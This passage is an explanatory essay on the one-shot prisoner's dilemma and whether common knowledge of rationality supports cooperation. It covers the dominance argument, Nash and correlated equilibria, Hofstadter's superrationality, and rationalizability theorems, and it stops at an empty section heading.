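# Does common knowledge of rationality lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma?

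## The prisoner's dilemma and what its players are assumed to know

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects without seeing what the other does. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other chooses, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Philosophers and social scientists use the game to model a common problem in which people who each sensibly pursue their own goals all end up worse off than they could have been. The standard view is that two rational players who meet once will both defect. A minority of philosophers and game theorists argue instead that rational players who know enough about each other can foresee that they will choose alike, and that both should therefore cooperate. Much of the disagreement depends on what "rational", "know" and "alike" mean, so these terms need defining first.

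Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, devised the game in early 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford, in notes that Rasmusen (2005) dates to May 1950.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the story (*Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997), a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers both the same terms. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both are convicted but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent is cooperation (with the other suspect, not the prosecutor), and confessing is defection.

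### The payoffs and the case for defecting

The two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Row picks a row of the table below and Column picks a column. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each pair of choices lists Row's first, so in (C,D) Row cooperates, Column defects, and Row gets 0. The four payoffs have standard letters: T for the temptation to defect alone (here 3), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (2), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1), and S for the sucker's payoff of cooperating alone (0). Any numbers with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma, and the basic argument depends only on this order.

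The numbers in the payoff table represent everything a player cares about, selfish or not. Someone who would feel bad about exploiting a cooperator, and would on balance rather share the reward, ranks R above T and so is playing a different game. Appealing to the players' kindness doesn't resolve the dilemma, because the payoffs already reflect any kindness they feel.

The argument for defecting is that Row does better by defecting whatever Column does. If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. One action *strictly dominates* another if it gives a higher payoff against every choice the other player could make, so D strictly dominates C for Row. The table looks the same from Column's side, so D strictly dominates C for Column too. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each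 if both had cooperated.

For this argument, Row needs to know only Row's own payoffs, not Column's payoffs, intelligence or state of mind. The usual argument for defection therefore doesn't require common knowledge of rationality, although textbooks tend to assume it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes a variant in which such knowledge matters. In it, Column's payoff for defecting alone falls from 3 to 1.5, and the other payoffs stay the same. Column now does best to cooperate with a cooperator (2 against 1.5) and to defect against a defector (1 against 0), and so has to predict what Row will do. Defection still dominates for Row. If Column knows Row's payoffs and knows that Row is rational, Column can predict that Row will defect, and so defects as well.

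Allowing the players to randomise changes nothing, but the arithmetic is worth having. Let Row cooperate with probability p and Column with probability q, independently of each other. Row's expected payoff is the sum of the four payoffs, each weighted by its probability:

3(1 − p)q + 2pq + 1(1 − p)(1 − q) + 0·p(1 − q) = 1 + 2q − p.

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Row controls p, the probability that Row cooperates, but not q, the probability that the other player does, so Row does best with p = 0 whatever q is. If p and q had to be equal, each player's expected payoff would be 1 + p, which is highest when both are certain to cooperate. Defenders of defection vary p while holding q fixed, which defenders of cooperation think is not legitimate when the players reason alike.

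### Nash equilibrium

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) gives the original definition. It says that one combination of strategies "counters" another if each strategy in the first earns its player the highest possible payoff against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium point is a combination that counters itself.

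The only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is (D,D). At (C,C), Row can switch to D and get 3 instead of 2. At (C,D), the same switch gives Row 1 instead of 0, and Column can gain equally at (D,C). At (D,D), a player who switches alone gets 0 instead of 1. Randomising adds no other equilibria, because a player who cooperates with any positive probability could do better by lowering it.

The word "alone" is important here, because the test for an equilibrium changes one player's choice and holds the other's fixed. (D,D) is indisputably the only equilibrium, but that result cannot by itself persuade someone who doubts that the other player's choice *would* have stayed the same. The dominance argument has the same limitation, because it also compares two payoffs within one column of the table.

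### Knowing the game, and knowing each other

In game theory, players have *complete information* if they know who is playing, what each player can do, and what payoffs follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) separates uncertainty about these matters from *strategic uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what the other players will do, and from uncertainty about what they are thinking. A player can have complete information and still face both other kinds of uncertainty. The prisoner's dilemma is also a game of simultaneous choice, which means that neither player has learned the other's choice when making their own, even if they choose at different times.

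Most of this literature uses "rational" in a minimal sense. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) call a player rational if he or she maximises utility given his or her beliefs, which need not be true or even sensible. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in a passage in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, says that games do not call for any special kind of rationality. On his view, other people's acts are, like chance events, facts about an uncertain world, and a player has more or less confident beliefs about them. Some defenders of cooperation want a richer notion, on which a rational player also takes account of being one of several who reason the same way. Much of the disagreement is over whether this richer notion is legitimate.

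The players in this debate also know things about each other's knowledge. A fact is *mutual knowledge* in a group if everyone in the group knows it. It is *common knowledge* if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose instructor, Peter, is going to be late. Each student arrives knowing this, so it is mutual knowledge, but each may think that nobody else knows. Then one student says aloud that Peter will be late again. The others already knew this, but now each also knows that the rest know it, that the rest know that too, and so on, which makes it common knowledge.

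The formal definition of common knowledge is recursive. A proposition A is represented by the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and K¹(A) is the set of worlds in which every player knows A. K²(A) is then the set in which every player knows K¹(A), K³(A) is the set in which every player knows K²(A), and so on. A is common knowledge in the worlds that belong to all of these sets. In this framework, whatever a player knows is true. Aumann and Brandenburger use a looser standard and count a player as knowing anything that he or she believes with probability 1. When beliefs might be false, many authors use the term "common belief" instead.

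Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels of knowledge about what others know, which is hard to achieve in practice. The philosopher David Lewis introduced the term in 1969, and the game theorist Robert Aumann brought it into economics in 1976, as Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) recount in *Common Knowledge, Regained*. Theorists have known for about four decades that uncertainty about timing can prevent it. Suppose Ann sends Bob a message that takes either one or two seconds to arrive, and Bob cannot tell when she sent it. After two seconds, Ann is sure that Bob has it. But Bob may have only just received it, in which case he must allow that it took one second and that Ann is not yet sure he has it. Ann therefore does not know that Bob knows that she knows he has it. Waiting another second settles that level but not the next, and the same problem recurs at each further level, so the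 message may never become common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses propose a definition that avoids the problem by not requiring everybody to come to know at the same moment. It agrees with the traditional definition wherever knowledge does not change over time, as in a single simultaneous game between players who start out with common knowledge. The difficulty therefore affects how real people could get into that situation, but not the reasoning within it.

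Row and Column are assumed to have complete information and to be rational, and all of this is common knowledge. It does not follow from the definitions that Row knows what Column will do. In a simple coordination game, for example, Ann and Bob each pick High or Low. They get 2 each if both pick High, 1 each if both pick Low, and nothing if they differ. Ann is certain that Bob will pick Low, so she picks Low. Bob is certain that Ann will pick High, so he picks High. Both get nothing, although each made the best choice given their beliefs and can consistently regard the other as rational. A rational player might pick either High or Low, so neither player could work out the other's choice just from knowing that the other was rational.

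Aumann and Brandenburger distinguish between kinds of knowledge and observe that knowledge of *choices* leads directly to equilibrium. If each player is rational, knows his or her own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each is a best reply to the rest. This requires no common knowledge, and the players need not even know that the others are rational. But it is unclear how players who choose simultaneously could know one another's choices, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry also notes. They have to derive this knowledge from what they know about the game and about each other, and the two camps derive it differently.

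Accurate prediction is not enough to justify cooperation. Suppose Row knows that Column will cooperate. If Column's choice is fixed, Row does best to defect. An argument for cooperating therefore requires the stronger claim that the forecast would have been different if Row had chosen differently.

### Three meanings of "correlated"

Both camps describe the players' choices as correlated, and the word covers at least three things that are easy to run together.

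Sometimes it describes only what happened, namely that the players' choices matched and the outcome was (C,C) or (D,D). Two players who both follow the dominance argument match every time, because both defect, and nobody takes that as a reason to cooperate.

One player's choice is sometimes evidence about the other's, meaning that Column is more likely to cooperate given that Row cooperates than given that Row defects. The extreme case is a player who faces an exact replica, built so that the two of them do the same thing. Choices are *causally independent* when neither has any effect on the other. Causally independent choices can still be strong evidence for each other, just as one copy of a newspaper is excellent evidence of what is in another copy. Choices can also match without being evidence for each other. If Column is certain to defect whatever happens, an observer who knows this learns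 nothing more about Column from seeing Row defect too.

The dominance argument is harder to defend when a player treats their own choice as evidence of what the other will do. The argument rests on a theorem that a strictly dominated action is not the best one under any beliefs about the other player. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry points out that the theorem holds only for a player who believes that the other's choice does not depend on their own. Cooperating may be rational for Ann if she thinks that Bob will match her choice and that it is transparent to him. This is the easy case, because Bob can respond to what Ann does. The replica in a sealed cell cannot respond, and philosophers remain divided over whether the evidence alone is enough to make cooperating rational.

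The remaining sense comes from a technical literature that Aumann began in 1974. Here the players tie their choices to *signals from a shared random device*, as drivers at a crossing do with a traffic light. Their choices are then statistically linked because the signals are. Such a device can help greatly in a coordination game, where a coin toss that both players see is enough to get them to the same place. It does little for the prisoner's dilemma. A coin that sends the players to (C,D) on heads and to (D,C) on tails would give each an average of 1.5, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. The player assigned C would also do better to ignore the coin, since D yields 1 more under every signal. The standard game theory concept of "correlated equilibrium" is about correlation through signals, so despite its name it does not support the idea that one player's choice is evidence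 for the other's.

The question has two parts. The first is whether complete information and common knowledge of rationality let the players foresee that their choices will match. The second is whether foreseeing this would give either of them a reason to cooperate.

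## The argument that rational players will choose alike and so cooperate

One way for players to work out each other's choices is to start from the symmetry of the game. Row and Column face the same table, know the same things and are equally rational, so whatever one of them concludes, the other should conclude too. Philosophers call the reasoning that follows the symmetry argument:

1. Both players are rational.
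2. Both have the same information about a game that looks the same from either side.
3. One problem has one rational answer.
4. Both players will therefore choose alike.
5. Both players know all of this.
6. Each therefore knows that only (C,C) and (D,D) can occur.
7. (C,C) pays each player 2, and (D,D) pays each player 1.
8. Each player should therefore cooperate.

In this argument, each player wants only a higher payoff, and cooperates because 2 is more than 1, not out of kindness or trust. Defenders of defection start from much the same assumptions and reach the opposite result. In *Accounting for the "Tragedy" in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Tilley (1994) sets out to explain the view that fully informed, rational players must end up with an outcome that both like less than mutual cooperation.

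### What each assumption is for

Complete information makes the two players' problems the same. If Column's payoff for defecting alone were 1.5 instead of 3, and Row didn't know this, Row would be wrong to think that Column faced the same problem. Rationality then makes their answers the same by ruling out miscalculations and whims, which could lead two people with the same problem to answer differently.

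Common knowledge of rationality lets each player rely on the other making the same choice. Two players could be bound to choose alike without either of them knowing it, and then neither could use the fact. Suppose both players are rational, but Column suspects that Row decides by tossing a coin. Column then has no reason to expect their choices to match, and defects. If Row knows about the suspicion, Row can predict this and defects as well. If Column has no such suspicion but Row thinks that Column might, Row still has to allow for Column defecting. The same problem can arise at each higher level of knowledge, so it isn't enough for each player to know that the other is rational. The dominance argument for defecting doesn't require the players to know anything about each other's rationality.

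### Rapoport, Davis and Hofstadter

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces the argument to Anatol Rapoport's *Two-Person Game Theory* (1966). In Howard's restatement, with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, the players are perfectly rational and fully informed about the game and each other. Row infers that Column is a very similar individual in the same position, who will necessarily do whatever Row does, just as two good students will get the same answer to the same sum. Howard calls this an unusual argument and compares it to A. J. Ayer's example of a Calvinist who abstains from sin in order to *have been* saved. Howard also compares it to the case of a citizen who knows that one vote won't decide the election. Voting would still be worthwhile if it made it necessary that many like-minded citizens had voted too.

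According to Howard, Rapoport did not press the argument and later backed another solution, the "metagame" analysis of Nigel Howard (a different Howard), in which players choose rules for responding to each other instead of just choosing C or D. Rapoport's doubts in 1966 were about the word "rational". In a passage that Marinoff quotes in *Strategic Interaction in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rapoport says that either rationality is not well defined in games of this kind, or the definition that works in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, gives paradoxical results here. Rapoport then suggested splitting the concept into individual and collective rationality. If Rapoport is right, the symmetry argument is better evidence that "rational" needs defining than that the players should cooperate.

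The philosopher Lawrence Davis defended the argument in "Prisoners, Paradox, and Rationality" (1977) and "Is the Symmetry Argument Valid?" (1985). Reiner (1995), in "Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma", describes Davis's version as an attempt to show that *under certain conditions* the rational course in a single play is to cooperate. Much depends on what the players must know for those conditions to hold. Reiner examines this question, drawing on Lewis's and Aumann's work on common knowledge and on the logician Jon Barwise, who had distinguished three views of what common knowledge is. The choice between stronger and weaker notions matters to any argument like Davis's, because if the players have only mutual knowledge of each other's rationality, Row can know that Column is rational and still wonder whether Column thinks Row chooses by tossing a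 coin.

The cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1985) gives the fullest statement of the argument in *Metamagical Themas*, which reprints a *Scientific American* column of June 1983. Hofstadter had invited twenty friends to play a single round, in which each sent in one letter, C or D, as their move against all nineteen others. The payoffs were $5, $3, $1 and nothing, so each player would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Most defected. Hofstadter's argument relies less than Howard's restatement on the players being similar people, and more on a view about reasoning. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without any contact, because arithmetic is the same everywhere. Hofstadter holds that the same is true of any valid argument. If reasoning alone settles what to do, all rational players will reach the same answer, and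 they need only ask which answer is better for each of them if everyone gives it.

If Row expects a match because Column is a similar person, the expectation rests on evidence and comes in degrees, whereas an expectation based on valid reasoning being the same for everyone should be certain. An online essay, *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, tries to get from the first kind of expectation to the second. It starts with a player who faces an atom-by-atom replica, where most people find cooperation intuitive, and then changes the replica's hair colour, height and taste in food. These changes don't seem to matter as long as the two still decide about prisoner's dilemmas in the same way. The essay then argues that the assumption that both players are rational guarantees that they will.

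Hofstadter knew that "if I choose C, then everyone will choose C" sounds like a belief in magic, and blamed the word "choose". Children work out what 507 divided by 13 is; they don't choose it. A better wording is that if reasoning leads one player to C, it will lead the others to C as well, because they are no different as rational thinkers. Hofstadter applies this even to a player who has everyone else's answers in sealed envelopes on the desk. Someone who has written 49, checks the division and corrects it to 39 changes their belief about what the other envelopes contain, without imagining that the answers inside have changed.

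Hofstadter calls players who reason this way *superrational*. The definition is recursive, because superrational thinkers take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers when they decide what to do. Each relies on the others to be rational, on the others to rely on this, and so on. Superrationality requires more than common knowledge of rationality, since the players must also agree on what follows from it. Two players with common knowledge that both accept the dominance argument would not be superrational, and would defect. A superrational player who knew that the opponent was such a player would have no reason to cooperate either, because they would not expect the opponent to make the same choice as them.

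Superrational players don't always pick the same action, because they may all pick the same way of randomising. In Hofstadter's "Platonia dilemma", twenty people can each send a telegram, and the sender wins a billion dollars if exactly one telegram arrives. Nobody wins if all twenty send one or if none do. The best common rule is for each to send with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38 per cent chance that somebody wins and each player a chance of just under 2 per cent. In a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, the best common rule is to cooperate for certain. But if the temptation payoff is 5 instead of 3, two players who each cooperate with probability p can both expect 1 + 3p − 2p². This is highest at p = 3/4, where each expects 2.125, slightly more than the 2 they would get by both cooperating. In general, superrational players randomise whenever T + S is greater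 than 2R. The claim that only (C,C) and (D,D) can occur is therefore true only if randomising is ruled out or the payoffs make it pointless.

Hofstadter also saw that a little doubt can undermine this reasoning. In an example from an argument with his friend, the mathematician Bob Wolf, twenty people sit alone, each facing a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back seems the obvious choice until a player realizes that someone might waver, and then that everyone else is probably having the same thought, which is a much better reason to push. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and thinks that cleverer players would fall into it faster. If the other nineteen decide independently, holding back pays more on average only if each of them is at least 89 per cent likely to do the same.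 This isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who was sure that the others would hold back would hold back too. But it illustrates why defenders of the symmetry argument ask for common knowledge and not just a good opinion of the other player.

### Two unstated premises

All these versions assume that reasoning gives a single answer, but the minimal definition of rationality doesn't imply this, because it lets players hold different beliefs. Ann and Bob were both rational in that sense, and they chose differently in a symmetric game. The replica example supports a weaker conclusion than the online essay draws from it, because a replica decides by the same process, while another rational player only has to make choices that fit his or her own beliefs.

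The essay responds to part of this. It treats a decision theory as a function that takes a situation and a set of preferences and returns the best decision, and argues that such a function can't give different outputs for the same input. If two options are equally good, it should return both. This is a reasonable requirement for a theory, but it doesn't ensure that the players choose alike when there is a tie. It also leaves open whether Column uses the same function as Row, which Row needs to know.

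Hofstadter and Wolf disagreed about this premise. Wolf held that the prisoner's dilemma has no rational solution, so nobody can tell what the others will do, and one should therefore defect. Hofstadter objected that someone who thinks there is no rational answer isn't entitled to the "therefore". Wolf's position is more defensible than Hofstadter allows. Dominance gives a reason to defect whatever the others do, so a player who thinks the others are unpredictable can still have a best choice. But Wolf can't consistently say that there is no rational answer.

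The argument also requires that the players' choices would still match if Row chose differently. That the players will choose alike is a claim only about what they will actually do. Comparing 2 with 1 and picking the larger assumes that both outcomes are open to Row, which is true only if Column would cooperate if Row cooperated and defect if Row defected. Hofstadter's arithmetic example illustrates the difference. Before doing the division, the schoolgirl can correctly think that if the answer turns out to be 49, the boy will write 49 too. But the answer is 39, and if she had slipped and written 49, he would still have written 39. Which of these two kinds of "if" a player should use in deciding is a separate dispute.

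The sum also differs from the game in what makes an answer right. If a teacher promised both children a prize for both writing 49, they might well write it, but the prize would not make 49 the answer to the division. In the symmetry argument, the rational answer is whichever one would be better for the players if they all gave it. Hofstadter partly concedes the difficulty, calling the phrase "take your pick" completely misleading because the players are following what they believe to be compelling logic. But then something other than the comparison of payoffs should make C the logical answer, and Hofstadter offers nothing else, instead describing the reasoning as "a benign circle of logic", one that supports itself whether a player ends up at C or at D.

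### Two players who both defect also match

The steps up to the sixth are compatible with mutual defection. If the dominance argument is correct, D is the only rational choice, so both players choose it and their choices match, as the symmetry argument predicts. In Rapoport's own later essay on the prisoner's dilemma, one prisoner works through the dominance argument and decides to confess. The other is in the same situation, reasons the same way and confesses too. Rapoport proposes that they be trustworthy and trusting, and doesn't suggest that noticing the symmetry would keep them from confessing.

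A game theorist can thus accept that rational players will choose alike but deny that they should cooperate. If D is the rational choice, (C,C) is ruled out along with (C,D). Both (C,C) and (D,D) remain possible only from the viewpoint of a player who has worked out that the choices will match but not what they will be. The argument for cooperating has to reach its conclusion from what the player knows at that stage.

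The argument requires a stage at which the players know they will choose alike but don't yet know what they will choose, which is awkward if they are supposed to know everything relevant. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* raises this problem. If Alice knows what Bob will do, and knows that she will do the same, then she already knows her own decision and has nothing left to decide. And if each player planned to do the opposite of what they predicted the other would do, the predictions would never settle. Citing Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, the essay concludes that unlimited reasoning power is an incoherent assumption, and it gives the players very large but finite powers instead. While these players are still deciding, they know only that their choices will match, and so they cooperate.

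The two theorems establish only that no single procedure can settle every mathematical question. A procedure can still settle many questions, and a game with two choices for each player may well be one of them. The regress is also less of a threat here than in other games, because a player who simply wants the best reply to a prediction will defect whatever the prediction is, and so doesn't need to finish predicting. The essay's better point is that deciding *is* finding out what one will do, so nobody can treat their own decision as a known fact while making it. This allows for a player who knows that the two choices will match but doesn't yet know what they will be. It doesn't show that such a player should rank the two matching outcomes and choose the better, because that again assumes that the choices would match whichever one the player made.

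### The gain from switching

Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, considers what happens if both prisoners, Andrea and Bryan, reason by symmetry. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten. Andrea concludes that she and Bryan will both stay silent. She should then notice that she could avoid the year in prison by confessing instead. Collins argues that staying silent is therefore not rational, because a rational choice must be stable against such alternatives. Collins adds that the two choices are causally independent, so Andrea's confessing would not make Bryan confess.

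The defender answers that Bryan can notice the same thing. If a sound argument persuades Andrea to switch from silence to confession, it will persuade Bryan too, and she will serve five years instead of none. Hofstadter says that choosing D undermines one's reasons for choosing it. He gives the example of two friends with nearly identical taste in music. One plans to go to concert A and hopes that the other, Jane, will go to concert B and report on it. Jane's report would be valuable because she hears music in the same way, but she will want to go to A for the same reason. On Hofstadter's account, the pressure to defect in the prisoner's dilemma comes from hoping that the other player is dumber and will do the opposite.

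This reply succeeds against a player who hopes to get 3 by defecting alone, because Row can't count on exploiting Column with a thought that Column can have too. But once Row gives up that hope, Row should expect Column to defect, and against a defector Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row can defect for this reason without hoping that Column is dumber. To give Row a reason to cooperate, the defender has to add that if Row returned to cooperating, Column would have done so too. Collins denies this, and the reply doesn't establish it, because Column's ability to follow Row's reasoning doesn't show that Column would also depart from that reasoning if Row did.

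Collins also considers a version that needs only a probable match, which the philosopher Mark Sainsbury raised and rejected. Let m be the probability that the prisoners choose alike, whichever choice Andrea makes. She can expect 5m years if she confesses and 10 − 9m if she stays silent, so silence is better when m is above about 71 per cent. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth m + 3(1 − m), or 3 − 2m, and cooperating is better when m is above 75 per cent. Marinoff's analysis gives the general condition, which rearranges to

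m > (T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)].

Since T − S is larger than R − P, the threshold is always above one half. A player who thinks the probability of a match is one half or less should therefore defect in every prisoner's dilemma.

Collins rejects the calculation because it falsely makes one prisoner's decision conditional on the other's. This reason is insufficient, since causally independent choices can still be evidence for each other. Andrea could reasonably think that Bryan is more likely to stay silent given that she does. Collins needs to argue that she shouldn't count such evidence when she decides, a point on which causal and evidential decision theorists disagree.

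Even someone who accepts the calculation needs a value for m. Marinoff tries to supply one by defining a *collectively rational* player as one who maximises expected payoff and sets m equal to the probability that the other player is collectively rational. Two collectively rational players cooperate if each is certain that the other is collectively rational, and a collectively rational player defects against someone known not to be. The definition is circular, though Marinoff thinks it may be permissible to define a collective trait in terms of the collective. A more serious problem, which Marinoff acknowledges, is that prisoners who can't communicate and will play only once can't find out the probability. If two collectively rational players underestimate it, both will defect. Common knowledge of rationality makes each player certain that the other is collectively rational only if "rational"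 already means "collectively rational".

### Games without symmetry

The argument gives no guidance when the two players face different problems, and it can fail even in a game that is still a prisoner's dilemma for both. Suppose Column's payoff for defecting alone is 9 instead of 3, with everything else unchanged. By the formula above, Column needs to be more than 90 per cent confident of a match before cooperating, while Row still needs only 75 per cent. If both put the chance at 80 per cent, Row should cooperate and Column should defect, so reasoning from a probable match leads them to choose differently. If both are certain of a match, both still prefer (C,C), but they can no longer justify that certainty on the grounds that they face the same problem.

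In many games, "choosing alike" has no clear meaning because the players have different options. For example, a buyer decides whether to pay and a seller decides whether to ship the goods. Someone describing the game can label both paying and shipping "cooperating", but the players' equal rationality gives no reason to pair these two acts. To keep the idea behind superrationality in such games, theorists have to replace the appeal to symmetry with an explicit assumption about what each player foresees.

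## Theorems on what common knowledge of rationality implies

Defenders of the symmetry argument usually state it in ordinary language, where an extra premise can go unnoticed. Since the 1980s, game theorists have built mathematical models that specify exactly what each player believes, and have used them to prove what common knowledge of rationality implies. In the prisoner's dilemma, it implies mutual defection. The proofs for this game are short, and the disagreement is about how they define a rational choice.

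### States, choices and beliefs

Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a simple kind of model with a list of *states*, each of which is one way things might be. For each state, the model specifies what every player chooses and which states each player considers possible. A player believes a claim at a state if the claim is true in all the states the player considers possible there. Players always know their own choices, so Row makes the same choice in all the states Row considers possible at a given state.

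Two states are enough to represent players who know that they will choose alike. The example below is Bonanno's, with Column's beliefs filled in.

| State | Row's choice | Column's choice | What each player considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | C | C | only α |
| β | D | D | only β |

At α, Row knows that Column cooperates, Column knows that Row knows this, and so on, because neither player considers any other state possible. The players' choices match in both states, so in each state it is common knowledge that they match.

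We have not yet assumed that the players are rational. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann 1987) gives the usual test, under which a player is rational at a state if no other action would have a higher expected payoff given the player's beliefs there. At α, Row believes that Column cooperates. Row gets 2 by cooperating and would get 3 by defecting, so Row is not rational. At β, Row believes that Column defects, and gets 1 by defecting instead of 0 by cooperating, so Row is rational. The same is true of Column. Common knowledge that the choices match is therefore compatible with either state, but common knowledge of rationality is compatible only with β.

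### Deleting dominated strategies

The basic theorem is due to Bernheim and Pearce, in separate 1984 papers, and to Tan and Werlang, who treated it formally in terms of beliefs in 1988. Dekel and Gul state it in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*. If the game and the players' rationality are common knowledge, each player chooses a strategy that survives the repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies. (In a game with a single move, a strategy is just an action.) One first deletes every strictly dominated action, then any action that is strictly dominated in the smaller game that remains, and so on until there are none left to delete. Game theorists call the surviving actions *rationalizable*.

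Each round of deletion after the first requires one more level of knowledge. The first round requires only that the players are rational, because a rational player never chooses a strictly dominated action. A player who also knows that the other is rational expects the other to choose one of the surviving actions, and so won't choose an action that is strictly dominated in the smaller game. For the third round, each player must also know that the other has this knowledge, and common knowledge of rationality includes this level and all the later ones. Dekel and Gul add that nothing stronger follows in general, since every game has a model in which rationality is common knowledge and the players might choose any of the surviving combinations.

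In Ann and Bob's coordination game, neither action is dominated, so all four pairs of choices survive the elimination of dominated actions, including the two in which their choices don't match. So common knowledge of rationality doesn't guarantee the assumption in step 3 of the symmetry argument, that a problem has only one rational answer.

In the prisoner's dilemma the step happens to be true. The first round deletes C for both players, and the procedure stops because only (D,D) is left. That round uses only the dominance argument, which requires no knowledge about the other player. Learning more about the other player's rationality can't reverse the result, because later rounds can only delete actions.

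In the variant where Column's payoff for defecting alone is 1.5, the argument for mutual defection requires Column to know that Row is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls games of this kind "common knowledge PDs". The first round deletes C for Row but nothing for Column. Suppose Column thinks that Row will cooperate with probability r. Column then expects 2r from cooperating and 1.5r + (1 − r) from defecting, so Column should cooperate if r is above two thirds. But if Column knows Row's payoffs and knows that Row is rational, Column must set r to zero, and the second round then deletes C for Column.

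The name is a little misleading because a single level of knowledge is enough. Column has to know that Row is rational, but Row doesn't have to know anything about Column. Knowing that Row is rational removes a reason to cooperate that Column might otherwise have had, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the symmetry argument.

### Correlated equilibrium

One can use Aumann's theory of *correlated equilibrium* to check whether any shared random device could make cooperation rational. Suppose the device picks a pair of actions, one for each player, with probabilities that both players know, and each player sees only their own action, as a recommendation. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by deviating from a recommendation while the other follows theirs.

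Such a device can be valuable. In one of Aumann's examples, a version of the game of chicken, two players each yield or push ahead. Both get 6 if both yield and 0 if both push ahead. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. The device picks one of the three pairs of actions in which somebody yields, each with probability one third. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or push ahead, and so expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from pushing ahead. A player told to push ahead knows the other will yield, and so gets 7 from pushing ahead instead of 6 from yielding. Both do best to follow the device, and each gets 5 on average. Without it, the only equilibrium that treats the players equally gives them 4⅔ each.

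No device helps in the prisoner's dilemma. Let a, b, c and d be the probabilities that it picks (C,C), (C,D), (D,C) and (D,D). Whenever Row sees the recommendation C, the device has picked either (C,C) or (C,D). Weighted by these probabilities, Row's payoff from following the recommendation is 2a + 0b, and Row's payoff from defecting instead is 3a + 1b. Row is willing to follow it only if

2a ≥ 3a + b, which means that a + b ≤ 0.

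Probabilities can't be negative, so a and b are zero. The same calculation for Column shows that a and c are zero. This leaves d = 1, so the only correlated equilibrium is for both players to defect every time.

The result holds even for a device that makes the players' choices match. Suppose it picks (C,C) or (D,D) with equal probability. When Row sees C, Row is certain that Column has seen C too. But Row gets 2 by following the recommendation and 3 by defecting, so Row won't follow it. The coin toss between (C,D) and (D,C) also fails, even with a larger temptation payoff. In Aumann's version of the dilemma that payoff is 6, so the toss gives each player an average of 3, which is more than mutual cooperation gives. The player told to cooperate would still rather defect.

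Aumann's main theorem is that if the players have a *common prior*, and it is common knowledge that every player maximises expected payoff given their information, then the pattern of their choices is a correlated equilibrium. A common prior means that any differences between the players' probabilities come from differences in their information. The players don't need an actual device to send them signals, because whatever private information they have can serve as signals.

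In Aumann's model, a player's information includes the player's own choice, which raises the question of whether Row could learn about Column from Row's own choice. Aumann calls this paradox "illusory", because the player learns from the information that led to the choice, and the choice itself adds nothing. Suppose Row and Column both went to a school that taught its pupils to cooperate. Row can conclude from this that Column may well cooperate. Row's own decision to cooperate is no further evidence, because Row already knew about the school. The players' choices can therefore be highly correlated, but Row can't get more favorable evidence about Column by choosing differently.

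The common prior is the most contested part of the theorem. Aumann points out that without it, very different outcomes are possible, including one in which both players of a zero-sum game expect to win 3. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, assume only common knowledge of rationality and derive a weaker kind of equilibrium, which allows the players to have different priors. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann’s Model of Strategic Conflict*, disputes Aumann's claim that this kind of rationality inevitably leads to correlated equilibrium. These disputes don't affect the prisoner's dilemma as long as Row's beliefs about Column stay the same whichever action Row considers. Row's expected payoff is then 1 higher from defecting than from cooperating under every prior.

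### How much knowledge an equilibrium needs

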